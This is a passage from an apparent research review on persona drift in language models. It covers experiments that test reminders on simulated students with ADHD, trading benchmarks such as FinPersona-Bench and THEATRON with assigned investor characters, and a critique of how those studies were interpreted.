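Leins and colleagues tested reminders as a remedy for drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms in the latest messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Some conversations had three reminders at fixed times. Others had a reminder whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value.

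| Reminder | Timing | Average score, start → end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 → 7.6 | None |
| Whole persona repeated | Fixed | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona repeated | After drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| General reminder to follow the persona | Fixed | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| General reminder to follow the persona | After drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
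| Corrections to specific behaviours | After drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could start to have an effect. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, and for the two general kinds of reminder it meant sending more, typically four or five instead of three. Repeating the whole persona worked slightly better than telling the model to remember it.

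The specific corrections worked best by far, but the comparison favoured them because the language model that wrote them used the judges' ratings for each of the 18 symptoms to try to return those same ratings to their starting values. The corrections might work less well on behaviour that the scale doesn't cover.

Scores may also have fallen because the conversation moved to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms. Calculating E(*t*) would require a second group of students with few symptoms. Leins and colleagues left such students out because earlier research had found negligible drift in them. If the scores of students with few symptoms stayed level, the decline in the other students would also be a decline in E(*t*), though scores near zero have little room to fall.

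### Choices over many steps

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a cautious, balanced or aggressive character for 200 simulated days of trading, in which each trade changed the model's balance. One version of each agent had the character only in its system prompt, while another also received a reminder every day. In a flat market that gave no reason to trade, the reminded agents held 49% of their money in cash, compared with 36% for the others, and stayed slightly closer to the target for their character.

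In a market crash, the gap between the two versions' losses was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Safder and colleagues conclude that the unreminded agents' instructions were losing their influence, arguing that a fixed difference in caution would have produced a constant gap. But the losses are cumulative, so the gap can grow even if the difference in caution stays fixed. Suppose one agent starts with 40% of its money in stocks, another starts with 60%, and neither ever trades. When the market has fallen by 10%, they have lost 4% and 6%, a gap of 2 percentage points. When it has fallen by 40%, they have lost 16% and 24%, a gap of 8 points.

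The reminders may also have acted as new instructions. The aggressive agents' reminder included the instruction "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which is blunter than the description of their character. In the flat market, it moved the agents further from their cash target in 16 of 18 models, while the cautious reminder brought agents closer to theirs in 17. A forceful daily instruction could have both effects even if the agents had forgotten nothing. The published formula for the unreminded agents includes only the persona and the current day's observations. If the program followed that formula, the context never grew, so fading attention can't explain the results.

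In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models trade Apple or Tesla shares over 102 days as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. With the plain persona prompts, each type of investor traded differently from an agent with no persona. However, the program sent the persona at every step, and they didn't compare early decisions with late ones.

High retention of a trait can mean that a model has reduced its character to a single action. As an overconfident investor, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, whatever the news or the price. The most cautious agents in the study's foraging game were just as rigid. In contrast, GPT-5.4-mini's results varied widely when it played an overconfident investor in Apple. Five runs with the same prompt and market data ended anywhere from a large loss to a gain.

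A one-time induction may have less effect on later choices. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making? (2026)* induced an emotion before the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players use their wins and losses to learn which card decks to avoid. On average, the emotion made no significant difference to long-run choices, although anger made the agents less sensitive to penalties. Emotions are normally temporary, so this is only indirect evidence about traits.

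There is therefore very little direct evidence on how long an induced trait affects choices. Neither trading simulation reports E(*t*), although it could be calculated from daily cash holdings for Safder and colleagues' cautious and aggressive agents. The three-story games don't provide this evidence either, because their agents carried only their last answer from one stage to the next. *PTCBENCH (2026)*, a test of how context changes models' personalities, leaves to future work experiments that alter a trait and follow its effects over time.

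Such an experiment could use Ding and colleagues' copying method. Researchers would give agents opposite traits, let them work for thousands of steps, and offer copies of each agent the same gamble at regular intervals. In some runs, they would delete the persona after the first few decisions. If E(*t*) then fell to zero, the trait depended on the prompt; if E(*t*) stayed high, the agents' own history was enough to sustain the trait.
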